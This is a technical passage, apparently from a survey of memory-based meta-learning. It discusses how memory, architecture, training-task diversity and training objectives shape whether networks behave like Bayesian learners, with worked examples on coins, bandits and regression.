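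Comparing repeated training runs can also reveal a failure. In the fixed-arm bandit, four of the five RL² runs earned 50 and the average of all five was 56.1, so the fifth must have earned about 80 and the other four were suboptimal. But agreement between runs doesn't show that they are optimal, because they can all fail in the same way. In the Ray Maze, all five RL² runs and all five variBAD runs learned to spin in place and earned exactly 0, while First-Explore averaged 0.47.

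## Limits set by memory, architecture and trial length

An agent that stops exploring too early may still have a network that could represent the optimal strategy. Other agents may fail because their network's memory can't hold what that strategy requires, or because the method the network has learned stops working in runs longer than those in training.

### How much there is to remember

After twenty pulls, a two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 has about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 combinations of counts of each reward on each arm, the same numbers as in the earlier problem of dividing twenty flips between two coins. Storing the full history takes 40 bits, and storing the counts takes 11. After 100 pulls, the history takes 200 bits and the counts take 18.

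The bandit agents of Mikulik and colleagues had memories of 512 numbers, which seems like enough, though nobody knows how to measure precisely how many distinct states a trained network can use. Mikulik and colleagues warn that overly strong regularisation (constraints that keep a network simple) can reduce the number of usable states below what the optimal policy requires.

Counts are enough because the results are exchangeable, meaning that the prior gives them the same probability in any order, so the order provides no evidence about the task. But exchangeability doesn't guarantee a short summary. Mikulik and colleagues chose distributions for which a few running totals suffice. With Cauchy noise, an ideal predictor could forget the order of the observations but would have to keep every value.

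When the task changes during a run, the order of observations matters. For example, the two coins that land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2 might be swapped with probability 0.1 before each new toss. The correct forecast of heads is then 0.31 after three heads followed by three tails, and 0.69 after three tails followed by three heads. A predictor that only counted heads and tails would give 0.5 both times. Three tosses can lead to eight different beliefs, but only four different counts.

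The belief about which coin is in use is still a single number, so the summary can stay short even without exchangeability. It gets longer if every switch brings in a coin with a new, unknown bias, because an ideal predictor then has to consider each possible time of the last switch and keep the counts since then.

### Agents that see only a fixed window

A simple way to limit memory is to show the network only the last k steps. For a coin whose bias has a uniform prior, we can calculate how much this raises the loss. Any k tosses are equally informative, so a predictor with a window of k tosses never has a lower expected loss than a full-memory predictor has on toss k + 1. On the 20th toss, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.523 nats with full memory, 0.564 with a window of five tosses, 0.637 with a window of one and 0.693 with no memory.

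In their prediction and bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with feedforward networks that received a fixed window of past steps. Short windows greatly reduced performance. For the dice and the low-noise Gaussian, a window covering the full 20-step run brought performance almost back to the LSTM's level, but on some other tasks performance levelled off as the window grew.

These agents were meant to show what happens when the network cannot implement the optimal policy. That limit explains the results for short windows, but not a plateau that persists when the window covers the whole run, because the network then has the complete history as input. That plateau is more likely to occur because a feedforward network has trouble learning to combine 20 separate inputs.

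### Coins that change without warning

Genewein and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained networks to predict coin tosses where the bias changes at unannounced times. They compared the networks with three algorithms:

- KT, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, forecasts heads with probability (heads + ½)/(tosses + 1). It is exactly Bayesian for a coin that never changes, under a prior that favours extreme biases.
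- PTW, or Partition Tree Weighting, averages over ways of cutting the sequence into segments by repeated halving. For eight tosses it considers 26 of the 128 possible divisions, which keeps the computation cheap.
- LIN allows a switch at any step and keeps a weight for each possible time of the last one, so its memory grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

PTW and LIN are each exactly Bayes-optimal when the switching times follow the algorithm's own prior. Transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks all learned to approximate the Bayes-optimal algorithms accurately and behaved as if they were inferring both the switching times and the biases.

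A recurrent network of fixed size can come close to LIN, an algorithm whose memory keeps growing, probably because most of LIN's weights soon become negligible. Once there is strong evidence of a switch, the earlier tosses hardly affect the forecast, so a network can discard them with little loss of accuracy.

Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor with no memory can't match the Bayesian mixture, and extend the proof to predictors that see only the last k observations.

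### What each architecture finds easy

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, compared four architectures on tasks with known answers. One was Mamba, a state-space model whose memory updates depend on the input. In the first task, the network sees one pair at a time from a hidden one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The ideal forecast gives equal probability to every output not yet seen. The second task uses a hidden Markov model with five states. In the third, associative recall, the network reads 16 pairs of symbols and then must give the partner of any symbol it is shown.

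For the first two tasks, the table shows the average difference in entropy, in bits, between the network's forecast and the exact one.

| Architecture | Hidden mapping | Hidden Markov model | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed, but can't carry a belief forward while the hidden state changes. This is too strong as a general claim, since the LSTMs of Genewein and colleagues did well on coins whose bias changed. The hidden Markov task has an added difficulty, because each sequence begins with a new set of transition and emission probabilities that the network must remember and apply at every step. Agarwal and colleagues' LSTM also had nine layers, which can make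 training hard. At one point they limit the finding to "our training protocol".

Such details can greatly affect a transformer's error on the same task. Another transformer of almost the same size as the one in the table, with settings chosen for this task, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the table's 0.049. Mamba's error of 0.024 bits is lower than that of the table's transformer, but this is poor evidence that its architecture is better at this kind of inference.

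Theory supports the recall result more firmly. A transformer keeps the earlier symbols available and can look up the one it needs, whereas a recurrent network or state-space model must store every pair because any of them might be needed later. Arda and colleagues analysed a regression task in which a key identifies the past input the network needs. With R keys, attention needs a width that grows only like log R, while the class of state-space models they studied needs a width roughly proportional to R.

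They also tested practical models on a bandit reward-prediction task, scoring them from 0 (ignoring the history) to 1 (matching the Bayesian predictor). As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width needed to score 0.8 stayed between 10 and 24 for the transformer but grew rapidly for Mamba-2.

State-space models did better when the relevant input was always a fixed distance back. In a version where rewards arrived 16 steps late, the smallest transformer that scored above 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 that did. The transformer's context has to hold enough past inputs to both bridge the delay and average out noise. Mamba-2 uses a short filter for the delay and summarises the remaining evidence in its recurrent state.

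A model may not need to look up individual items in its context when the data are exchangeable. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) proposes a simpler operation that pools the whole context and so ignores order. Its computation grows linearly with context length, rather than quadratically as in standard attention.

### Runs longer than those in training

The training loss does not constrain a network's predictions beyond the length of the training sequences. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 coin tosses and tested them on up to 4,096. LSTMs handled the extra length best, and the transformer performed poorly beyond 256 tosses. Switching between coins may help recurrent networks, because old tosses lose their relevance and the memory can stay within the range it had during training. A transformer may have to process positions, and distances between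 positions, that did not occur in training.

Agarwal and colleagues' transformer did better. Trained on 20 steps of a hidden Markov model, it had an average error of 0.0125 bits over 30 steps and 0.029 over 50. They take the smooth increase as strong evidence that the network learned a general recursive procedure. The errors are small, but the 50-step error is about 380 times the error at the training length, so the procedure isn't fully independent of position.

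Another version, trained without attention in its top two layers, had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, but this rose to 0.56 bits at 30 steps and 1.79 at 50. A network can therefore be nearly perfect at the training length and fail soon after it.

In one case the error has an exact description. *Universal priors* considers transformers that receive no information about position and use only softmax attention and operations on single inputs. Softmax attention takes weighted averages, so the output depends on the proportions of the different inputs and not on how many there are. If such a network learns the correct posterior for n observations and then receives m, it computes a fractional posterior,

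P(θ) · P(x_1 … x_m | θ)^(n/m), rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose the transformer was trained on sequences of four coin tosses, with a uniform prior on the coin's bias, and then sees 30 heads in 40 tosses. The exponent on the likelihood is 1/10, so the network treats the data as three heads in four tosses and forecasts 0.667. The correct forecast is 31/42, or 0.738. More tosses still make the observed proportion more reliable, but the prior keeps the weight it would have after only four. If the training sequences are long, that weight is small, which helps to explain why these transformers can still do well on longer inputs. Adding one distinctive marker to the input would remove the restriction in principle, because the number of tosses can be calculated from the marker's share of the average.

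A longer trial also changes the best policy for an agent that acts. If a known arm pays 0.57 and an untried arm has a uniform prior, the break-even payoffs worked out earlier show that the best first pull is the untried arm in a three-pull trial but the known arm in a two-pull trial. An agent trained only on two-pull trials would start with the known arm in a three-pull trial too, even if its memory worked perfectly at any length, because it has no information that a third pull is coming.

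### The best policy for a limited memory

If the network cannot represent the Bayes-optimal policy, perfect training finds the best policy it can represent. That policy may differ from Bayesian behaviour in kind, not just in accuracy.

The coin predictor with a window of one toss, for example, does best by forecasting 1/2 on the first toss and then giving probability 2/3 to a repeat of the last result. It assigns heads-heads-tails a probability of ½ · ⅔ · ⅓ = 1/9, and heads-tails-heads a probability of ½ · ⅓ · ⅓ = 1/18. Any prior over coins with a fixed bias gives these two sequences the same probability, so this predictor isn't Bayesian under any such prior.

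The restriction to coins with a fixed bias is necessary because, if we allow arbitrary processes, every predictor is Bayesian under some prior. We can always choose a prior that puts all its weight on a process whose probabilities match the predictor's forecasts. For this predictor, that process is one in which each toss repeats the previous one with probability 2/3. Calling a network Bayesian is therefore informative only if we first specify which tasks its prior may cover.

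Limited memory can also make randomness useful. Suppose an agent earns a reward by pressing left and then right, but cannot remember its first press and sees the same input both times. Any deterministic policy presses the same button twice and fails, while pressing at random succeeds a quarter of the time. An ideal Bayesian never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always at least as good.

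Arda and colleagues work out the bounded optimum for one-layer networks that estimate a fixed regression coefficient. An exact Bayesian learner gives all past examples equal weight and lowers that weight as examples accumulate. The simplest forms of attention and state-space model can't do this, because the weight they give an example can depend only on its age. Small weights make the network learn too slowly at the start, while large weights make it effectively rely on a few recent examples, so its estimate stays noisy.

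The best compromise for this kind of attention is to average over a limited window, and for the state-space model it is to let old examples fade exponentially. With one input, and a variance of 1 for the inputs, the prior and the noise, the formulas give a window of about 30 examples for a run of 100 steps and 300 for a run of 10,000. In the 10,000-step run, the total excess squared error is about 200 for attention and 173 for the state-space model, whose weights on old examples fade by about 0.6% per step. Changing only the length of the training runs would therefore change what these networks learn, although the exact Bayesian's forecasts don't depend on run length.

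Normalisation or extra layers remove this restriction, but practical models showed the same tendencies. Arda and colleagues trained single-layer versions of a transformer and Mamba-2 on two filtering tasks, one where the ideal weights were equal and one where they faded exponentially. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's on the first task, and the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the second. Starting each network from weights that favoured the other pattern largely closed both gaps. Both architectures could therefore represent either solution closely, but they differed in which solution they learned more easily.

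These networks give less weight to older examples even when the coefficient never changes. Such a network could look, from its forecasts alone, like a Bayesian learner that expects the coefficient to drift, although no training task contained drift.

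## What prior the inner learner has

If a network's forecasts can fit a prior that nobody built into its training tasks, "the network's prior" needs a more careful definition. It could mean the distribution the designer intended, such as one over all coin biases between 0 and 1, or the finite set of tasks sampled during training. It could also mean the implicit prior, which is the prior, if one exists, under which the trained network's forecasts or actions would be Bayesian.

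The intended task distribution and the set of sampled tasks are almost interchangeable when a simulator supplies a new task for every run. They differ when training reuses a fixed collection, say 1,000 coins. The training loss then averages over those coins, and the predictor with the lowest loss is the Bayesian whose prior contains only those coins. Experiments show that trained networks often behave more like a Bayesian whose prior is the intended distribution.

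### Reading a prior from forecasts

Suppose a trained coin predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 before any toss and 0.6 after one head. If its implicit prior belongs to the Beta family, these two numbers identify it. A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as having already seen a heads and b tails, so the forecast after h heads in n tosses is

(h + a) / (n + a + b).

The first forecast gives a/(a + b) = 0.5, so a = b. The second gives (a + 1)/(2a + 1) = 0.6, so a = 2. The prior is Beta(2, 2), which favours biases near 1/2. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), would have given 2/3 after one head.

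More forecasts can test the assumption. Under Beta(2, 2), the forecast for heads after one tail must be 0.4. If the network forecast 0.45 instead, it would give head-tail a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and tail-head a probability of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. These probabilities would depend on the order of the tosses, as they did for the predictor that was given only the last toss, so the network would have no implicit prior over coins with a fixed bias. The martingale property allows a similar check when the family of priors is unknown.

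The same method works with more than two symbols. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studies sequences in which the last few symbols determine the probabilities of the next one. When those probabilities come from independent Dirichlet priors, the ideal forecast adds a constant α to the count of each symbol. Fitting α to a network's forecasts therefore shows how strongly the prior pulls them towards equal probabilities.

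Forecasts on short runs can't distinguish every pair of priors. For example, a prior that puts equal weight on two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.276 and 0.724, gives exactly the same forecasts as Beta(2, 2) throughout every run of three tosses. After three heads, the probability of heads on the fourth toss is 0.700 under the two-coin prior and 0.714 under Beta(2, 2). After ten heads, the probabilities for the next toss are 0.724 and 0.857.

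Runs of T tosses determine only the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θ^T under the prior, where θ is the coin's bias. For 20 tosses, a prior on only 11 suitably weighted biases can match all 20 averages of the uniform distribution. So even if a network trained on 20-toss runs made optimal forecasts, we couldn't tell from those forecasts whether its prior covers every bias or only 11. Longer test runs would distinguish the two priors, but training didn't constrain the network's forecasts at those lengths.

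Some histories never occur in training. If every training coin has two heads or two tails, a head followed by a tail has probability zero. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, and the learner can make any forecast after that history without increasing its training loss. An agent's policy also affects which histories occur. If the agent never pulls an arm, training provides no information about how it should respond to that arm's rewards.

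Actions also reveal less than forecasts, because they show only which option the agent prefers. In the two-pull choice between an unknown arm and one with a known payoff, a Bayes-optimal agent chooses the known arm first when its payoff exceeds 0.556 under a uniform prior, or 0.533 under Beta(2, 2). Varying the payoff until the agent switches could reveal its prior, but only if the agent maximises expected reward, because an agent that dislikes risk would also switch at a lower payoff.

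### When a network goes beyond its training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared the intended task distribution with the set of tasks sampled from it. Each task was a hidden vector w of eight numbers. A transformer saw pairs of an input x and a target y, where y = w·x plus noise with variance 0.25, and predicted each target from its input and up to 15 earlier pairs. They drew the training vectors once from a standard Gaussian and reused them. They drew new inputs and noise for every run, so the network could memorise the tasks but not the runs.

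They compared the transformer with two Bayesian predictors. One has a prior containing only the sampled vectors. Its estimate is their weighted average,

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the noise variance, so vectors that fit the earlier pairs well get more weight. This predictor minimises the training loss. The other has the whole Gaussian as its prior, and its estimate is ridge regression, ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y collect the earlier inputs and targets. Ridge regression minimises the expected loss on new tasks from the Gaussian.

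A one-dimensional example shows how much ridge regression and the sampled-set predictor can differ. Suppose the sampled set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and a new task has a slope of 0.2. After one pair with x = 1 and y = 0.2, ridge regression estimates 0.16, while the sampled-set predictor estimates 0.66. After ten such pairs, their estimates are 0.195 and almost exactly 1. With more evidence, the sampled-set predictor puts more probability on a wrong slope, because its prior excludes the true one.

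With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the sampled-set predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also found that training on more data per task made the transformer less like ridge regression until the number of tasks reached a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more data brought it closer to ridge regression on both training tasks and new ones.

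Although the transformer succeeded on new tasks, it had a higher training loss than the sampled-set predictor, which is optimal on the training tasks by definition. If training had reached that optimum, the transformer would have done worse on new tasks, because just above the threshold the sampled-set predictor still did much worse on them than ridge regression. The "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title refers to this departure from the optimum. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but under the intended prior.

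Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network simply blurs the sampled vectors because it can't store thousands of them precisely. They built a predictor that replaces each vector with a small Gaussian cloud centred on it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this smoothed predictor. They also drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and transformers above the threshold learned the best predictor for that distribution. The network therefore learns the shape of the distribution the tasks were drawn from, rather than producing ridge regression regardless of the data because of its architecture.

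The threshold also grew slowly with the size of the problem, from roughly 16,000 tasks in 8 dimensions to 33,000 in 16 and 66,000 in 32, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Adding layers or width to a small transformer raised the threshold. Adding width to the larger one had no effect, which suggests that storage capacity wasn't the limit there.

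### Whether the intended prior lasts

To check whether the transformers above the threshold just needed more training to learn their sampled tasks, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller model for four times as long. Its threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, didn't move. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, nevertheless dispute the conclusion. They studied coin-like draws from urns, linear regression and a classification problem. In all three, networks trained on a moderate number of tasks first behaved like a Bayesian with the intended prior and later like one whose prior was the sampled set of tasks.

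They explain the change as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The predictor with the sampled set has a lower training loss but is more complex, because it has to store every task. After N training steps on D tasks, they put the log-odds in favour of the sampled-set predictor at

γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − C(D).

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss, and C is a penalty for its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data for each predictor. The fitted constants γ and α control how quickly evidence builds up during training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Early on, the penalty dominates, so the network generalises. Later, the loss advantage can outweigh the penalty, and the network switches to memorising. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the time until the switch. Adding tasks raises the penalty and shrinks ΔL, so this time soon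 becomes very long.

The formula models the network's forecast as an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds. With only three constants fitted for each set of 11 training runs, it closely matched the transformers' forecasts, including in conditions left out of the fitting. For linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. The complexity measure is less well supported, because in three classification settings it gave poor results until Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five.

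A Bayesian with a mixed prior would also change the weights as the run went on, so an average with fixed weights doesn't match what that Bayesian would compute. Suppose the sampled set contains coins with biases 0.8 and 0.2, the intended distribution is uniform, and training has given the two predictors equal weight. After 51 heads and 49 tails, the sampled-set predictor forecasts 0.765 and the uniform one 0.510, so their average is 0.637. A Bayesian who started with equal weights would by then give the sampled set almost no weight and forecast 0.510. If the formula holds on such runs, a network halfway through the change has no single implicit prior over coins. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on sequences from training tasks, where long runs like this one hardly ever occur.

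Wurgaft and colleagues' direct evidence against Raventós and colleagues is a measure of relative distance, which is 0 when the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 when it matches the sampled-set one. It kept rising during training even with 256 or 512 tasks, where the network still generalised well after 100,000 steps. But the network was still getting closer to the generalising predictor in absolute terms. If the predictors were 0.25 apart, and the network's distance fell from 0.10 to 0.05 for the generalising predictor and from 0.30 to 0.20 for the sampled-set one, the relative distance would double from 0.1 to 0.2. The rise in relative distance is therefore consistent with an eventual switch to the sampled-set predictor but doesn't establish one. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the wait for that switch can also become infinite when the two predictors are nearly identical.

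In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. With few chains, the network memorised them. Above a first threshold, it generalised at first and switched to memorising later in training. The time before the switch grew with the number of chains, roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of chains and K₂ is a second threshold. This formula gives an infinite time at K₂, and Gibson and colleagues propose that beyond K₂ the network can't store and retrieve the chains reliably, so it never switches to memorising. No finite experiment can confirm that the switch never happens, but their analysis of individual chains supports the storage limit.

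The implicit prior can also change during training to assume a different kind of process. Early on, Gibson and colleagues' networks predicted the next state from how often each state had appeared in the sequence, ignoring which state came last. A Bayesian would predict this way if the states were drawn independently, but none of the training tasks consisted of independent draws.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) calculates when each kind of predictor should appear, without fitting any constants. Each document in the data has T words, drawn independently from one of D topics. A topic is a list of probabilities for K words, and the list is drawn from a uniform prior. The best predictor for a new topic adds one to each word's count, which is the coin rule with K outcomes. The best predictor for the sampled topics identifies the document's topic and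 uses that topic's probabilities.

The topics contain D(K − 1) unknown numbers. With N training documents, an ideal learner's loss exceeds that of a predictor who knows the topics by about

D(K − 1) / (2NT)

per word. With ten training words for every unknown number, the excess is 0.05 nats. The add-one rule, by contrast, belongs to a family of simple rules with K² settings, whatever the number of topics. With enough topics, a network therefore has the data to learn the add-one rule long before it can learn the topics themselves. Small transformers followed both predictions closely. Their loss on new topics fell at first, then rose as they specialised.

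Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that specialisation is inevitable as the corpus grows, unless something limits the network's parameters or its training. This agrees with the theory that the sampled set determines the optimum, and is compatible with Gibson and colleagues' storage limit. It also suggests why a network would learn a prior that its training loss doesn't favour. The rule for the intended prior is simpler, so the network can learn it from less data. The larger regression transformers remain the hardest to explain, because extra width didn't raise their threshold. Their failure to specialise may have more to do with how the optimiser finds solutions than with what the network can store.

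### The price of a finite set of tasks

Agents trained on a fixed collection of tasks face the same choice of priors, and for them there are bounds on how much reward the wrong one can lose. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, analyse the policy that is Bayes-optimal for N sampled tasks and ask how it does on a new task from the intended distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected cost exceeds that of the truly Bayes-optimal policy by at most

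√( 2 C² T² log(2|Π|/δ) / N ),

where C is the largest cost per step, T is the length of the trial and |Π| is the number of deterministic policies. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, so log|Π| grows in proportion to the number of histories, which is exponential in T. With five states, two actions and two levels of cost, ten steps allow about 10¹³ histories, and the bound is useless unless N is larger than that.

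Tamar and colleagues prove that some exponential dependence is unavoidable without further assumptions. In their example, each task has its own code of T binary digits, and the states the agent passes through usually spell out the code. Only the last action has a cost. There are 2^T codes, so even 2^T sampled tasks leave out about 37% of them. When the agent meets a missing code, it has no matching training task to learn from and may choose the wrong last action. The proof guarantees that some loss remains, but not that it is large.

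The example is hard because seeing one code doesn't help with another. Real task distributions usually have more structure, and Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, take advantage of it. They describe each task by d numbers, put a small Gaussian cloud around each training task and find the Bayes-optimal policy for the resulting smooth distribution. If f is the true prior and f̂ the estimated one, they show that this policy loses at most

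2 C T ‖f − f̂‖₁,

where ‖f − f̂‖₁ is the total absolute difference between the two densities. The proof takes two steps. Changing the prior from f to f̂ changes any fixed policy's expected cost by at most C T ‖f − f̂‖₁. The policy that is best under f̂ can therefore look better than the truly optimal one by at most that amount in each direction, which gives the factor of 2.

This bound shows why smoothing is needed. A finite set of points and a continuous density have the largest possible difference, 2, however many points there are, so the bound does not usefully limit the loss of an agent trained on the raw sample. The bound can be very loose even for similar priors. Suppose one arm gives an average reward of 0.8 in one task and 0.2 in another, while a second arm always gives 0.55. An agent with a 50:50 prior over the two tasks and one pull chooses the second arm. If the true odds are 60:40,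 the first arm is worth 0.56, so the agent loses 0.01, while the bound allows a loss of 0.4.

With smoothing and a reasonably smooth prior, the bound on the loss falls roughly as (log n / n)^(1/(2+d)), where n is the number of training tasks and d is the number of parameters that vary between them. If only one parameter varies, such as the position of a goal on a semicircle, halving the bound takes about eight times as many tasks. If ten vary, it takes about 4,000 times as many. The bound grows only linearly with the length of the trial, so the variety of the tasks matters more than the number of possible histories. Rimon and colleagues also applied smoothing to the task representation that variBAD learns, which improved results on unseen tasks.

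Their smoothed prior has the same form as the one that Raventós and colleagues' transformer outperformed. So a trained network can generalise better than simple smoothing, at least in regression, and these guarantees may understate how well it can generalise from a finite set of tasks. The guarantees also assume that the agent acts optimally for its estimated prior, which the outer loop may not achieve.

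A wrong prior usually harms a predictor less than it harms an agent. A Bayesian predictor's total excess loss from a wrong prior is at most the KL divergence from the true prior to the wrong one. If the true prior over coins is Beta(2, 2) and the network's is uniform, this bound is 0.125 nats for any number of tosses, because the predictor keeps correcting its forecasts as it sees the results. An agent may never get this correction. If its prior makes it certain that one arm's mean reward is 0.4, and it knows that another's is 0.55, it will never pull the first arm, even if that arm's mean reward is really 0.9, and it will lose an average of 0.35 on every pull.

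Simchowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study the problem of acting on a wrong prior. For Thompson sampling, a short argument bounds the lost reward. Let ε be half the total absolute difference between the true and wrong priors. Averaged over the histories that the true prior produces, the corresponding posteriors differ by at most 2ε at each step. Two samplers, one with each prior, can therefore be coordinated so that they choose differently at any given step with probability at most 2ε. Over a trial of H steps, the chance that they ever differ is at most 2εH. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, a difference can reduce the total reward by at most H, so the expected loss is at most 2εH². With ε = 0.001 and 20 steps, this bound is 0.8 out of a possible 20. With 1,000 steps it is 2,000, which is uninformative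 because the total reward cannot exceed 1,000.

*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers trained on regression tasks of varying difficulty can adapt optimally to the difficulty of a new task, and that this guarantee still holds under certain shifts in the task distribution between training and testing.

### Simplicity as a prior

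The broadest prior that theorists have proposed covers every pattern a computer can generate. In Solomonoff induction, the tasks are all the programs of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. A 10-bit program has 1,024 times the prior probability of a 20-bit one. The bound derived earlier for unknown tasks implies that a predictor with this prior has a total loss at most L ln 2 nats higher than one given the true program, where L is the program's length in bits, however long the sequence. For a 100-bit program, the limit is about 69 nats.

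Nobody can compute this predictor exactly, but meta-learning needs only samples from the prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) train networks on sequences generated by a universal Turing machine running random programs. Random bits produce short programs more often than long ones, in the same proportions as the prior, so the data already contains the preference for simplicity and the network learns it by minimising log-loss. They report that networks trained on such data can learn universal prediction strategies.

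The result is still only an approximation, with no theoretical guarantee. Some programs run forever, so a practical generator has to cut them off, and the network's ideal prior is then that of the limited generator. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument that no computable approximation keeps any of the original's optimality properties. It also points out that a learner given only the outputs doesn't know which distribution over programs produced them. The ideal learner would hold a prior over such distributions and update it during training, which is also impossible to compute.

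*Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes the same two-level problem for ordinary sequences. A transformer must learn the family of sources and their prior during training, then infer the parameters of the current source from its input. A preference for simplicity can enter at either level. Turing-machine data make simple tasks common, so the trained network should assign them higher prior probability within a run. Wurgaft and colleagues propose a preference between whole predictors that operates during training. It can favour the add-one rule over a stored list of topics even when no topic is simpler than another.

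Neither kind of simplicity guarantees that a network will learn the structure a person would notice. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar et al., 2020) compared people with a standard recurrent meta-learning agent on two sets of reinforcement-learning tasks. One set came from a compositional grammar, which builds complex patterns by combining simple rules. The other was a control set with comparable statistical complexity but without that structure. People did better than the agent on the structured tasks, while the agent did better on the control tasks.

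The agent succeeded on the control tasks, so it wasn't simply a weak learner, but its lower score on the structured tasks shows that it wasn't Bayes-optimal there. People bring expectations from outside the experiment, and those expectations evidently fitted the grammar better than what the agent had learned from it. Without the control tasks for comparison, a high score on the structured tasks could have hidden this difference, because an agent can earn a fair amount of reward from simpler statistical regularities.

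## What objective the inner learner has

Two agents can have the same prior and still act differently. A prior describes which tasks are likely, while the training signal determines what the agent learns to achieve in them. Take the earlier choice between arm A, whose success rate has a uniform prior, and arm B, which pays 0.55 on average. With two pulls, perfect training would produce a different policy from each of three signals:

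| Training signal | Resulting policy | First pull | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return over both pulls | Bayes-optimal | A | 1.108 |
| The better arm in each task, as a label | Thompson sampling | A with probability 0.45 | 1.074 |
| Records of a rule that tries A, then B | The same rule | A | 1.050 |

The first row is the RL² objective. The other two rows are forms of imitation, and they differ in what the network imitates.

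### Imitating an expert who knows the task

Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure that uses a separate expert for each training task. The network acts on its history alone. At each step, the procedure compares the network's action probabilities with the action the expert would have taken, using log-loss. The derivation for coin forecasts then applies, with the expert's action in place of the next toss, so the best output after history h is

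π(a | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) π*_θ(a | h),

where π*_θ is the expert's policy for task θ. If each expert always pulls the best arm, this is the posterior probability that arm a is the best one, and an agent that samples its action from it is a Thompson sampler.

Because the expert never needs to explore, the loss doesn't reward the network for actions that reveal useful information, so this training doesn't produce the Bayes-optimal policy. The agent also has to sample from its output, because if it always took the most likely action, it would pull B every time in the example.

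Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used expert labels to train DPT, the transformer that Chen and colleagues later tested. Each training example contains a record of interactions with one task, a state, and the best action in that state, which is the label. On five-armed bandits with normally distributed rewards, DPT's regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling, although the interaction records it trained on came from randomly chosen pulls.

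DPT can also outperform the algorithm that collected its data. In one experiment, each arm's average reward was a weighted sum of fixed features, but the data came from a Thompson sampler that ignored this structure. DPT had much lower regret than that sampler and nearly matched a UCB rule that knew the features. It was trained to predict the labels, which came from the true best arms, and used the sampler's pulls only as evidence.

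Lee and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained DPT produces the same distribution of trajectories as posterior sampling. For tasks with several steps per episode, the proof requires a change to the method. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor. A network that samples a new action at every step will go back and forth in the middle, while a posterior sampler picks one end and walks there. The modified DPT also receives a list of the states and actions in the current episode. During training, this list contains the expert's actions, so after one step to the left the network continues left, as an expert would if the goal were there. The list starts empty in each new episode. The original DPT has no such list, so the theorem applies to it exactly only in bandits.

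In a 10-by-10 room with an invisible goal, Lee and colleagues gave DPT records of random behaviour with an average return of 1.1. DPT's return was 61.5 on goals it hadn't seen in training. Without any initial records, it reached a higher final return than RL². In theory, no policy can beat a perfectly trained RL² agent on the whole trial's return, averaged over the training distribution. DPT's result doesn't contradict this, because the comparison used new goals and left out the reward lost while searching for them.

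### Imitating a learning algorithm

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) train a transformer to imitate another reinforcement learning algorithm. They run this source algorithm on many tasks and save its whole history on each, from the first attempts to the final policy. The transformer then learns, under log-loss, to predict each action from the history before it. The loss is lowest when the transformer outputs the source's own action probabilities, so a perfect copy explores too little wherever the source does.

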